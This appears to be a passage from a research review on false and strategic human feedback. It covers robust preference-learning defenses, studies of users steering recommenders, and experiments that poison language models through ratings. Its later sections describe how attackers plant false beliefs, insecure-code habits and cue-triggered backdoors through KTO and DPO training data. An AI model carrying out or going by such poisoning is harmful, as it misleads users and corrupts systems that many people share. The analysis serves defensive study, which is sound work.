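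Llama-2 7B, a language model, was also trained on existing human preferences with no added errors. On a dialogue task judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, the R³M version beat the starting model 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO and 62.3% for a rival method called SLiC-HF. With 800 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap between R³M and SLiC-HF is too small to show which is better.

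*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels one at a time during training. It drops labels that have a low probability under the current reward model, and reverses any label whose probability is below 0.1%. Cheng and colleagues prove that a flipped label must have a low probability if the model already fits the honest labels closely, but they give no bound on the final policy's behavior. Their main tests use random flips.

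In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button from 20,000 labels, 30% of them flipped. It succeeded 80% of the time with RIME and 22% of the time with the standard method RIME builds on. A simpler method, dropping the labels with the highest loss, reached 74%. With only 10,000 labels, RIME's success rate fell from 99.9% with 10% of them flipped to 92.2% with 20% and 38.8% with 30%. Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics to judge a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward, yet the robot learned consecutive backflips using RIME and 100 of the students' labels. However, these labels came from inexperienced students who were not trying to mislead anyone.

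Most of these studies consider attacks on a fixed dataset. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a system that requests comparisons as it learns. Their attacker intercepts the answers and changes them so that every behavior except a chosen one appears worthless. In a simulated grid where the best move was always to the right, the attack taught the system to move down. The attacker also had fewer answers to intercept over time, because the system requested fewer comparisons as its estimates became more certain.

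The defense repeats each comparison m times. It assumes that the attacker can flip at most C of the answers about any one behavior, and that the defender knows C. It raises the average result slightly so that the system keeps exploring behaviors that the attacker may have made look bad. If m is 90 and C is 10, an average of 0.40 becomes 0.46. With enough repetitions, the system still learns a nearly optimal policy. For large C, the number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to C, so the share of flipped answers the system can tolerate is fixed for a given level of error. Allowing the policy to fall twice as far short of optimal doubles that share.

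That share can be extremely small. In the test of the defense, the system chose the best action 97.72% of the time both with and without the attack. If the test kept the settings that Yang and colleagues report for their attack simulation, their formulas imply about 8 trillion comparisons per action, of which the attacker could flip about 5 million, or fewer than one in a million. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but no group of human labelers could supply that many comparisons.

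### Learning when most of the data is untrusted

All these methods need false labels to be a minority. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied what can be learned when they are not. In their setting, a share α of the data comes from the source of interest, and an adversary may choose the rest.

If only half the data is real (α = 1/2), an adversary can submit a shifted copy of it, leaving two clusters of the same size and shape with nothing in the data to show which is real. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. This approach, called list-decodable learning, works because false data that resembles the real data can bias the result only slightly, while false data different enough to cause a large error forms its own cluster, which the learner can treat as another candidate.

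Suppose each data point is one labeler's set of weights for humor, length and other features, and 30% of labelers are honest. A cluster must contain at least 30% of the labelers to be a candidate for the honest group, so there can be at most three candidates that don't overlap. When the goal is to estimate an average, the error of the best candidate is at most about σ/√α, where α is the fraction of labelers who are honest and σ measures how much the honest data varies. If 10% are honest, this bound is a little over 3σ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and it does not shrink with more data.

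The learner can then use a small trusted set to pick from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes a number of trusted points proportional to log(m), so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number of points. Conversely, if three trusted points would be enough to solve a problem, a learner with none can build a list of answers by repeatedly drawing three points at random from the untrusted data and treating them as trusted. When 30% of the data is real, a draw contains only real points about 2.7% of the time, so it takes about 37 draws on average to get one. The learner won't know which draw it was, but the list will contain a good answer.

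For preference learning, this suggests paying for a small, carefully checked set of labels to use alongside a large amount of user feedback. But the trusted labels must come from the people whose preferences the system is meant to follow, and deciding who those people are is not a statistical question.

### Hedging against a wrong reward model

Distributionally robust methods assume that the truth lies within some distance of the data or of the learned rewards, rather than counting false labels. They are designed to handle the bad cases within that distance.

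Low-quality training text can also lower the reward a model earns, and correcting the preference labels would not fix that. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which applies this approach to DPO, includes a test on film reviews that leaves the labels unchanged and adds low-quality text to the training stage before DPO. In that test, the resulting model earned less reward than one with a clean start, although the gap closed once both had drifted far enough from where they began.

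Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual version of distributionally robust optimization, which picks the policy with the highest reward in the worst plausible case, is too cautious. Their version minimizes regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for whichever rewards turn out to be true.

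Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.8, and the true scores may differ from these by up to 0.5 in total. The usual method guards against a drop of 0.5 in whichever answer the chatbot gives more often, so it gives each answer half the time, even though A scored higher. The regret method gives A 70% of the time. If B is really worth 1.3, the chatbot loses 0.3 the 70% of the time it gives A, for an average regret of 0.21. If A is really worth 1.5, it loses 0.7 the 30% of the time it gives B, for the same average regret. Any other split would make one of the two cases worse.

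Wang and colleagues turned this into a bonus for high-scoring answers that the chatbot rarely gives. They scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for real human preferences. The regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms, and 0.79 for the usual robust method. These scores measure resistance to over-optimization, in which training exploits errors in a reward model, rather than resistance to an attacker.

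In the earlier two-answer example, 15 coordinated labels shifted a question's reward gap by 1.56, and the trained chatbot gave B about 85% of the time. A regret method that allowed for an error of that size would give B about 55% of the time. On an untouched question with a gap of 1.39, it would still give A about 95% of the time. This suggests that hedging could greatly reduce the harm without making the chatbot split its answers almost evenly on every question. However, it would still give B more often than A on the attacked question, and the developer would have to choose how large an error to allow for without knowing how strong the attack was.

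### A low overall share does not protect every question

The 15 labels in that example made up only 0.15% of the dataset, and the same arithmetic works at any scale. In a dataset of a million labels, an ε of 0.1% allows 1,000 false ones. If each question has 20 honest labels split 16 to 4, 13 false labels are enough to reverse the majority, so the attackers can do this on 76 questions of their choice.

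This does not contradict the theorems, because they limit the average error. Bukharin and colleagues' bound weights each comparison by how often it appears in the data. The attacked question had 35 of the 10,000 labels and its reward gap was off by 1.56, so it adds only 0.0035 × 1.56², or less than 0.01, to the average squared error. A developer could have an excellent overall guarantee even though the chatbot gives the wrong answer whenever this question comes up.

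When comparisons vary along every feature, Mandal and colleagues' bound on the loss is proportional to ε divided by a coverage constant. The theorem applies only if that constant is at least five times ε. Rarely compared features make the constant small, so the guarantee may be weak or may not apply at all for a question that depends on them.

To protect a particular question, a developer has to limit the false labels on it. Yang and colleagues cap the number of flipped labels for each behavior, and they note that no algorithm can defend the system without such a cap. More honest labels also help. A 16-to-4 majority holds after 11 false labels are added, while a 160-to-40 majority holds after 119. But a company that wants this protection for every question an attacker might choose has to gather many honest labels on each one, including the obscure ones.

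### When an honest minority looks like an attack

Suppose 100 users compare two replies to a request for a recipe. Reply A is short, and reply B includes a long warning about allergens. Eighty choose A and twenty choose B. Those twenty may have food allergies and want the warning, or a company that sells allergen-free food may be paying them to choose B, and every user with an honest opinion prefers A.

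Suppose 80% of the labels in a dataset favor A and 20% favor B. The true share of users who prefer A is 80% if the labels for B are honest and 100% if a company is behind them. The dataset can be identical in both cases, down to the account names and the time of each click, so an algorithm that receives only this dataset must produce the same estimate in both. An estimate of 80% or 100% is therefore wrong by 20 points in one of the cases. An estimate of 90% is wrong by 10 points in both, and no estimate has a smaller worst-case error. Collecting labels from a hundred times as many users would not reduce this error if the labels split the same way. Adding each account's past labels gives the algorithm more information, but the same limit applies if those labels also match in both cases.

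This is related to the symmetry that Charikar and colleagues describe, but here the suspicious group can be any fraction of the data up to the developer's assumed ε, rather than having to be half.

A robust method has to assume which labels are false, and the assumption often works against the minority. If the developer sets ε at 20%, trimming removes all twenty votes for B, whoever cast them. RIME's proof has a similar weakness. Its argument for separating honest labels from flipped ones holds only if the reward model gives every honest label a probability above one half, which is impossible on a question where a fifth of people honestly disagree. Zhang and colleagues' study of disagreement showed that such questions are common.

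Checking flagged labels against another judge may not distinguish false labels from honest but unusual ones. Bukharin and colleagues found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R³M had marked as outliers, and took this as evidence that R³M finds corrupted labels. Some of those labels were probably mistakes, but a judge that shares the majority's taste would also disagree with honest people who have unusual preferences.

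Trusted labels can help distinguish honest feedback from false feedback because they add information from outside the dataset, provided that the trusted group includes users with minority needs. If 5% of users have food allergies, a randomly chosen panel of 20 trusted users has a 36% chance of including none of them. A developer relying on a panel with no allergic users would have good statistical grounds for discarding honest requests for allergy warnings.

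## Whether users shape their feedback, alone and together

The theory of misreporting and the methods for resisting it both assume that some people give false feedback on purpose. A randomized experiment with a music player in 2024 found that people change their feedback when they learn how an algorithm will use it. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), researchers at Google, had written in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behavior by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They expected users to pick whichever recommended item they liked best, apart from some random error.

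### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people online and built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from 196 hits in 16 genres, so nothing a listener did affected what came next; only the instructions differed.

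One instruction varied the listeners' incentive. Half read that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to find out what people in general like. Another instruction, just before the second session, varied what listeners knew about the algorithm. One group read that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third got no hint. Someone who simply reacts to each song would behave the same way whatever the instructions.

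Listeners who read that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, while those who read that listening time mattered used them on 6.4. The paper's abstract reports a ratio of 1.9, although these averages give 1.8. The ratio compares two groups given opposite hints, so it overstates the effect of either hint alone. Compared with listeners given no hint, the first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes and the second gave 3.0 fewer.

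The promise of personal recommendations also led listeners to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners gave up some enjoyment to sort through songs quickly and teach the algorithm more. People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes in response to the promise, compared with 1.5 for less frequent users.

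A volunteer who reads that likes matter might click "like" to please the experimenters, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain most of their results. Each listener saw only one version of the incentive instruction, and it didn't mention any buttons, yet the promise of recommendations affected every main measure. Listeners who read about listening time also cut back on likes, which their hint never mentioned. Cen and colleagues add that the likes hint significantly changed how much listening times varied from song to song, but they report p = 0.06 for that effect, which misses the usual threshold for significance. They also note that the promise made younger listeners skip more songs, while older ones mostly used other buttons. That is weaker evidence, since people of different ages might also try to please the experimenters in different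 ways.

The study found no significant difference in how closely listeners followed the hints between those who expected recommendations and those who did not. This fits the strategic explanation less well, because people trying to get better recommendations should follow the hints more closely when they expect to receive some. Cen and colleagues think that habits from services such as Spotify may have carried over to the listeners who did not expect any. Another possible explanation is that people act on a hint about useful feedback even when they have nothing to gain, which would be more cooperative than strategic.

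The extra likes may also have been sincere. Someone who enjoys twelve songs and clicks "like" on all twelve after learning that likes count has given the algorithm more information, all of it honest. The experiment had no independent record of what listeners thought of the songs, so it could not test this. The results are strong evidence that the amount of feedback people give depends on what they believe about the algorithm, but they do not measure how much of that feedback is false.

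Better evidence of false feedback comes from the survey that followed. It asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and gave examples. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These percentages are uncertain because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

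The individual answers are more convincing. One listener hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, hoping to hear more punk. Another person clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, and leaves videos playing in an empty room so that the site cannot pigeonhole them. Some people avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of the same artist. Others keep several accounts or browse privately so that a passing interest will not affect their recommendations.

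An experiment with a lab music player cannot show how common or effective such tactics are elsewhere. Cen and colleagues told listeners what the algorithm tracked, but users of real platforms have to guess and may guess wrong. Ten minutes of listening is too short to show whether people keep up the effort, and people may behave differently when the algorithm chooses their news or their work. The results are averages, so they don't show how many listeners changed their behavior. The study also leaves open whether strategic users end up better off, because the songs were random and no one could get a better second session by giving cleverer feedback.

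The conflict with the Google forecast is partly about definitions. Boutilier and colleagues describe a user who picks a track they don't prefer in order to get more songs by the same artist, and they count this as planning if the user believes the system is trying to help. They reserve "strategic" for users who think the system is pushing content against their interests, or who want to change what others see. By that standard, the Blink-182 listener was not strategic. Whatever the behavior is called, a developer who trains on that listener's thumbs-up will learn something false about the song.

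### Signals that people send on purpose

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and similar apps about the tactics they use on their feeds. The interviews took place between December 2022 and April 2023. Twenty-five of the users were aged 18 to 25, so the study's counts do not represent users in general.

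Platforms usually treat clicks, swipes and searches as implicit feedback, a by-product of using the app. Li and colleagues found that many people produce these signals deliberately. Twenty participants ignored or swiped past posts to teach the algorithm, 19 ran searches to change their feed, and 14 clicked on posts for the same reason. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, and one of them described this as letting the system cool down. One participant talked loudly about certain topics in the hope that the phone was listening.

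Much of this feedback is honest, as when someone quickly swipes past a boring video, but it becomes less honest when people tire of a repetitive feed. Participants who wanted more variety usually searched for something new, and some clicked on suggestions that had nothing to do with their interests. Another participant avoided the "Not interested" button even for posts that didn't interest them, because if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it.

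Many participants complained that the apps were spying on them, but only two described doing anything to protect their privacy. Both turned off personalization instead of sending false signals, and one turned it back on after finding the feed much less appealing.

### When a false signal helps the platform

Misleading a recommender can benefit its owner as well as the user. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) demonstrates this with a film service that sorts people too crudely. The service recognizes three types of user: those who click only on horror, only on comedies, or on anything. A user gains a point for clicking on a film they enjoy and loses one for clicking on a film they don't. The service gains a point for every click.

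Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user enjoys eight of the horror films and one comedy. If the user clicks on everything they enjoy, the click on the comedy makes the service rule out the horror-only type. The service then shows both genres equally, and the user clicks on 9 films out of 20, or 45%. If the user ignores the comedy, the service shows almost nothing but horror, and the user clicks on 80% of what it shows. The user and the service both do better in the second case because the service has no category for a horror fan who likes one comedy, and the false signal leads it to the closest fit.

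Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that strategic behavior never lowers the platform's payoff if the platform and the user want exactly the same thing. They prove the same for cases like the film service, where the platform's payoff depends only on what the user does, and the user's payoff is either equal to the platform's or its negative, depending on the film. These results assume that the user knows exactly how the algorithm works and that the platform does not change it.

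The false signals can mislead the platform when it considers a change. Suppose another user enjoys six of the ten horror films and five of the ten comedies. Honest clicking would give this user a 55% success rate, so they pose as a horror fan to get 60%. The platform then considers removing toxic films, which are four of the horror films this user enjoys and three of the comedies they dislike. After the change, the user could pose as a comedy fan and enjoy five films out of seven, or 71%, so both sides would gain. But the platform's records show a user who never clicks on comedies, so it would expect to lose clicks and might keep the toxic films.

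More generally, a tiny change to the algorithm can make the prediction badly wrong, even when the platform's models are flexible enough to describe almost any behavior. Adding more user types can also reduce clicks, because a user may switch to a different pose if a new type matches the current one more closely but brings worse recommendations.

A platform could respond by tracking behavior users haven't learned to control, such as how quickly they scroll. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect users to find out and adapt again. They recommend algorithms that give people no reason to misreport and that guarantee each user a minimum payoff. This resembles strategyproofness, but it applies to one person's feed, whereas the theorems on preference data concern one model shared by all labelers.

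### Rating things for other people's benefit

Many feeds use one person's behavior to predict what similar people will like, a method called collaborative filtering. A user can therefore try to change what strangers see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some users do this in organized campaigns. On TikTok, for instance, users have promoted books by marginalized authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing them.

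Fedorova and colleagues modeled when such campaigns work. In their model, the platform summarizes everyone's ratings as a set of patterns and drops the weaker ones. A pattern's strength is its singular value, a standard measure from matrix algebra. If n people each give a book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, that pattern's strength is √n.

Suppose four popular books have 100 fans each, and every fan rates their favorite 1 and everything else 0. Four other readers care only about a niche book, which they rate 1. Each popular book's pattern has a strength of 10, and the niche book's pattern has 2. A platform that keeps only patterns stronger than 5 drops the niche book's pattern and recommends popular books to all four niche readers.

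Suppose that 25 fans of each popular book agree to rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it. The ratings of the five books now overlap and the patterns mix, but the weakest pattern has a strength of about 6.8, so the platform keeps all five. The niche readers get their book, and the 100 volunteers still get their own favorites because they rated those 1, which is higher than 0.9. If they had rated the niche book only 0.3, the weakest pattern would have had a strength of about 3.2 and nobody's recommendation would have changed. If they had rated it 1.2, the platform would have recommended it to them too.

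Fedorova and colleagues conclude that, under their model, such a campaign can help the target readers without making any user worse off. Their main theorem assumes that the majority and the minority share no tastes, that the target readers like only the target item, and that every campaign member gives that item the same rating, which must fall within a certain range. The theorem also requires the platform's cutoff to fall between the strengths of the two groups' patterns. An appendix relaxes some of these assumptions but gives no procedure for finding a rating that works.

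The claim also depends on how the model measures welfare. It counts only how much each person truly likes the single item at the top of their feed, so it ignores the hours that volunteers spend on books they don't care about. Other minority readers, whose favorites remain hidden, cannot end up worse off because their recommendations were already worth zero to them. The model also leaves out the interests of authors whose books might lose readers to the promoted one.

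Volunteers would need to know a lot to choose the right rating. Fedorova and colleagues' procedure requires the platform's cutoff and facts about other people's tastes. They prove that it still works with somewhat inaccurate estimates, but few campaigners could make even those. The platform may have little reason to stop the campaigners. If it earns money from engagement, a campaign meant as a protest adds to its income, since the 100 false ratings in the example raise the total of all ratings by 90.

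To test the idea in a more realistic setting, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using records from about 85,000 users of the book site Goodreads. The model had to choose two of four books for each user. In the simulated campaign, 80% of the users who liked the most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelf and interacted with earlier work by one or more of the ten authors.

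The model then recommended the niche books far more often to test users who really had shelved them. In the version in which each volunteer boosted one author's earlier work, the rate rose from 10% to 100% for Allan Stratton's book and from 58% to 96% for K.A. Holt's. Each niche book had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test set. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%, but the measure was lenient. It counted a recommendation as at least partly correct if either of the two chosen books was right, which random guessing would achieve 83% of the time.

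The weakest part of the simulation is the size of the campaign, because no real movement is likely to recruit 80% of the readers of popular books. Because the improvement was so large, Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups would also succeed, but they did not test this.

### How small a group can be

Hardt and colleagues had provided a general way to study such collective action in 2023, as *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) recounts. Their framework, known as algorithmic collective action, starts with the group's share of the training data, α. The group also needs a strategy, which is a rule for how members change their own data. The model then trains on a mixture:

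training data = α × (the group's changed data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

Success is the share of new cases in which the trained model does what the group wanted. Researchers can then study how quickly success rises as the group grows.

For example, a group might want a feed to favor posts with a certain tag, so its members like every post that carries it. Let ξ be the share of everyone else's data that involves the tag, and suppose that all of those people dislike the tagged posts. A model that follows the majority on tagged posts will side with the group if

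α > (1 − α) × ξ

The group needs about 4.8% of the total if the tag appears in 5% of other people's data, but only about 0.1% if it appears in 0.1%. A small group can succeed by choosing a target that rarely appears in other people's data, as the 15 coordinated labelers did in the earlier example.

It can be hard to get people to take part in a joint effort when they would benefit without contributing. *Crowding Out The Noise* notes that social scientists have long studied this problem, known as free riding. For example, a fan whose favorite band becomes popular benefits whether or not they helped. Several groups may also try to steer the same system at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to this case and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

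*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) suggests that the necessary share can be tiny. It considers fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist. The fans add one of the artist's songs to playlists they already control. A recommender trained on playlists learns which songs tend to go together and in what order, so the position of the new song matters.

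The study tested two ways to choose that position. One takes advantage of sudden jumps in what the system recommends. A service shows only a limited number of songs, so a small rise in a song's score can move it from just below the cutoff to just above. The other relies on the fact that most songs appear in very few playlists. Suppose a rare song appears in only five, each time with a different song after it. If two fans put their artist's song directly after it in their playlists, theirs becomes the most common successor. Doing the same with a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists would take far more fans.

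Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried these strategies on a publicly available recommender from a major streaming company. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data (which would be fewer than 100 playlists in a dataset of a million) got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations, on average, as songs that appeared about equally often in training. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

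The factor of 40 is relative to other obscure songs, so it does not mean that the artist became popular. The researchers also edited the playlists themselves instead of involving real fans, so every member was certain to follow the plan. They ran the test away from the live service and any defenses it might have. Even so, 0.01% is far below the corruption fractions in most tests of robust learning.

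### The missing evidence on chatbots

All these studies concern recommendation feeds, and comparable evidence on people who rate chatbots is lacking. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback people give during conversations with chatbots and found that negative feedback is frequent in later messages and positive feedback is rare. A user who complains about an answer may be sincere or may be exaggerating to get a better one, and the study's annotations do not separate the two.

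Chatbot users may behave differently from people who steer a feed, who hope to see the result in their own recommendations, sometimes within minutes. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply may affect a later model that millions of people share, so each person has less to gain from exaggerating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which tested feedback tools with eBay users, found that requests for feedback often left the benefit to the user vague or unstated. In the music experiment, people who expected no personal recommendations gave less feedback.

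That argument applies mainly to people acting for themselves. Someone who wants to change how a chatbot answers everyone has more reason to give false ratings when all users share one model, and the TikTok campaigns suggest that some people will make the effort for a cause. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with the music player. They would tell some chatbot users that their ratings will train the next model and others that no one will use their ratings, then compare both groups' ratings with what the users say privately about the same answers.

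## Experiments on language models trained with false feedback

Researchers can measure what false ratings would do to a chatbot even without data on how often users give them. They create the false feedback themselves, mix it with ordinary feedback, train a model on the mixture and compare its answers before and after training. The results depend heavily on what the attacker can control. A chatbot user can only write prompts and rate replies. A paid annotator can label thousands of comparisons, and someone with access to the training files can also rewrite the answers.

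### Planting a claim with prompts and ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker cannot write the model's replies, so they have to get the model to make a false statement some of the time, then reward the false replies and penalize the true ones. If the model never makes the false statement, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, training has little left to change. The attacker hopes the effect of this feedback will carry over to other people's ordinary questions on the same subject.

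The team trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using KTO, a method that learns from single good-or-bad marks. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the other 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary feedback. In one test, the attacker's feedback planted a belief in an invented animal called a wag. In another, it planted false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 stock index, and in another it favored code with a known security flaw.

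The model answered questions with two options, one true and one containing a planted claim. It chose the planted claim about the wag 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after one form of the attack, and 65% after another. When the team let the attacker write training examples directly, it chose the planted claim 97% of the time. For the false news, the rate at which it chose the planted option rose from 34% to 81%, and for the insecure code the rate reached 53%.

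Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a model that chooses the planted claim 51% of the time no longer prefers the true answer overall and only slightly favors the false one. The 65% and 81% results are stronger evidence that the model had come to favor the false claims.

The attack barely affected the model's general ability. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short benchmark of academic questions, stayed at around 60%. Even when the attacker wrote the training examples, the score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A company that checked a new model only on general benchmarks would probably miss the attack's effects.

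### What the model says without a list of options

Multiple-choice questions test only whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stated false claim than to the alternative, not whether it would produce the claim itself when a user asks what a wag is. The later version of the study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore added open-ended questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

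Hillel and colleagues also tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of each coming from the attacker. The attack did much worse on these sets, and the trained models went back to their original answers about the invented animals and the false news. The set with the most false examples had 2,000, ten times as many as the main experiment. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, planted material appeared in 16% of answers. The team's conference poster reports 11% for an invented animal and 8% for false news at high volume.

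By contrast, with only 200 false examples, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make an existing behavior more common than to introduce a new concept that contradicts what the model has learned. The model could already produce the insecure code, whereas nothing in its earlier training described a wag. Feedback training can still plant new facts, since the attacker who wrote the training examples got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers. The attack seems to have been weaker for an ordinary user because that user lacked control over the examples.

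Some of the difference in results between the two kinds of question may come from the training rather than the questions. For the open-ended tests, the team trained the model at a fifth of the usual learning rate and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from breaking down.

If the pattern holds more widely, coding assistants that learn from users' reactions may be at greater risk from biased habits than from invented facts. A programmer who accepts a working but insecure solution might also reward it without meaning to mislead the model.

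The training method also made a large difference. According to the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, the effects persist under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. But with DPO the planted claim appeared in only 5% of open-ended answers, and the multiple-choice figure was 11%. The paper is unclear about whether that 11% is the total or the increase over the original model, but either way it is far below the 65% reached with KTO. This is somewhat reassuring for companies that train on comparisons, but less so for those that use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suit KTO.

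Hillel and colleagues also checked their results on a second model of the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B. With GPT-5, a much stronger model, they tested only whether an attacker could get it to produce the planted statements. It did so in 43% of attempts, so an attacker would have had planted statements to reward. They did not train GPT-5 on any ratings, so the experiments do not show how much such training would have changed its answers.

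### Why ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack

Hillel and colleagues tested whether honest feedback dilutes false feedback by adding ordinary examples to the false-news data. In the first version of the study, the model chose the planted news 32% of the time before training and 73% after training on 1,000 false examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a false share of about 9%. The later version also reports 73%, but gives a starting figure of 34% and a ratio of 1 to 100, a false share of about 1%, which would mean only 100 false examples. The team concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of false examples, not their share.

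Research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text, has found something similar. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that surprisingly few documents can poison a model, whatever the size of the model or its dataset. However, attackers who plant documents write the text the model learns from, which users who rate replies cannot do.

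The earlier rule for collective action helps explain this, since it depends on how much of everyone else's data involves the targeted topic. The ordinary examples were general-purpose feedback, and probably very few concerned the planted news, so adding thousands more did little to counteract the false ones. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The false examples all push the model in one direction, and the researchers suspect that the ordinary ones mostly push it in unrelated directions.

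On a live service, many users would ask about the stock market, and some would reward accurate answers. In the experiment, no honest users rated answers to the attacked question. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated feedback offers little protection, but it does not show how many honest ratings on the same question would defeat the attack.

The ordinary feedback also came from a collection that Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model. New feedback from real users might change the model more, and could weaken the attack or leave it unaffected.

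It is also unclear whether the attack would work on much larger datasets. Meta's reward model for heart emoji, described earlier, used a million examples. Two hundred false ratings would make up 0.02% of a dataset that size, a fiftieth of the 1% share in the dilution test. The attack would still work if only the number of false ratings matters, rather than their share, but nobody has shown this at that scale.

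The simulated company also had no defenses. In the main experiment, a single attacker supplied a tenth of all the feedback, using very similar prompts. A limit of ten ratings per person would have forced the attacker to use 20 accounts, and a search for near-duplicate prompts might have caught many of the examples. A user-level filter, which decides whether to trust a rating based on everything that user has submitted, would have had many similar submissions to examine. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

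The study shows that ratings alone can change more than a model's style. Its abstract makes the stronger claim that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes". The changes did outlast the conversations that produced them, but the main tests did not check whether they would survive later rounds of honest feedback. A service that retrains every few hours might undo the damage quickly, or it might give the attacker many chances to repeat it.

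### Attackers who can rewrite answers or flip labels

Earlier experiments gave attackers more power. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could edit the preferred answers in a preference dataset and add a hidden cue to the prompts. The attacker's goal was to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the cue is present.

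In one set of tests, the attacker altered 3% of the data so that the model would mention a chosen company, politician or political issue when given a cue. The cue raised the frequency of such mentions by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5 14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5 9B. Without the cue, most of the models mentioned these subjects about as often as models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would reveal little.

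Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the largest. In the Llama-2 family, it was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 13-billion-parameter model. These models are old and small by current standards, but the tests give no reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem.

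Another attack altered 5% of a dataset to make the model's answers worse when the cue appeared. It reduced helpfulness more than honesty, as measured by an automated scoring model. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model attacked, while honesty scores fell by less than 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the altered share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship, in which each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency of the planted name by a constant. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3 8B, the fitted formula is

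ln(f) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of the name and r is the altered share. An extra percentage point makes the name about four times as common. The formula gives a frequency of about 0.06% with no altered data, 4.5% when the share is 3%, and 79% when it is 5%.

The paper takes this as evidence that even a minimal amount of altered data can have a substantial effect. But the formula suggests that altering 0.1% of the data would make the name only about 15% more common, and it would still appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand. The danger for this model and this name is that the effect grows steeply once the share of altered data reaches a few percent.

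Fu and colleagues also tested Chowdhury and colleagues' noise-corrected version of DPO on these errors, which were not random. It reduced the average damage from attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, the best of the five methods tested, reduced the damage to 22.7 points, but it also changed the model's behavior more when the cue was absent.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few labels a malicious annotator needs to flip if they cannot edit the answers. They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, then looked for a smaller set of flips that would produce the same reward model.

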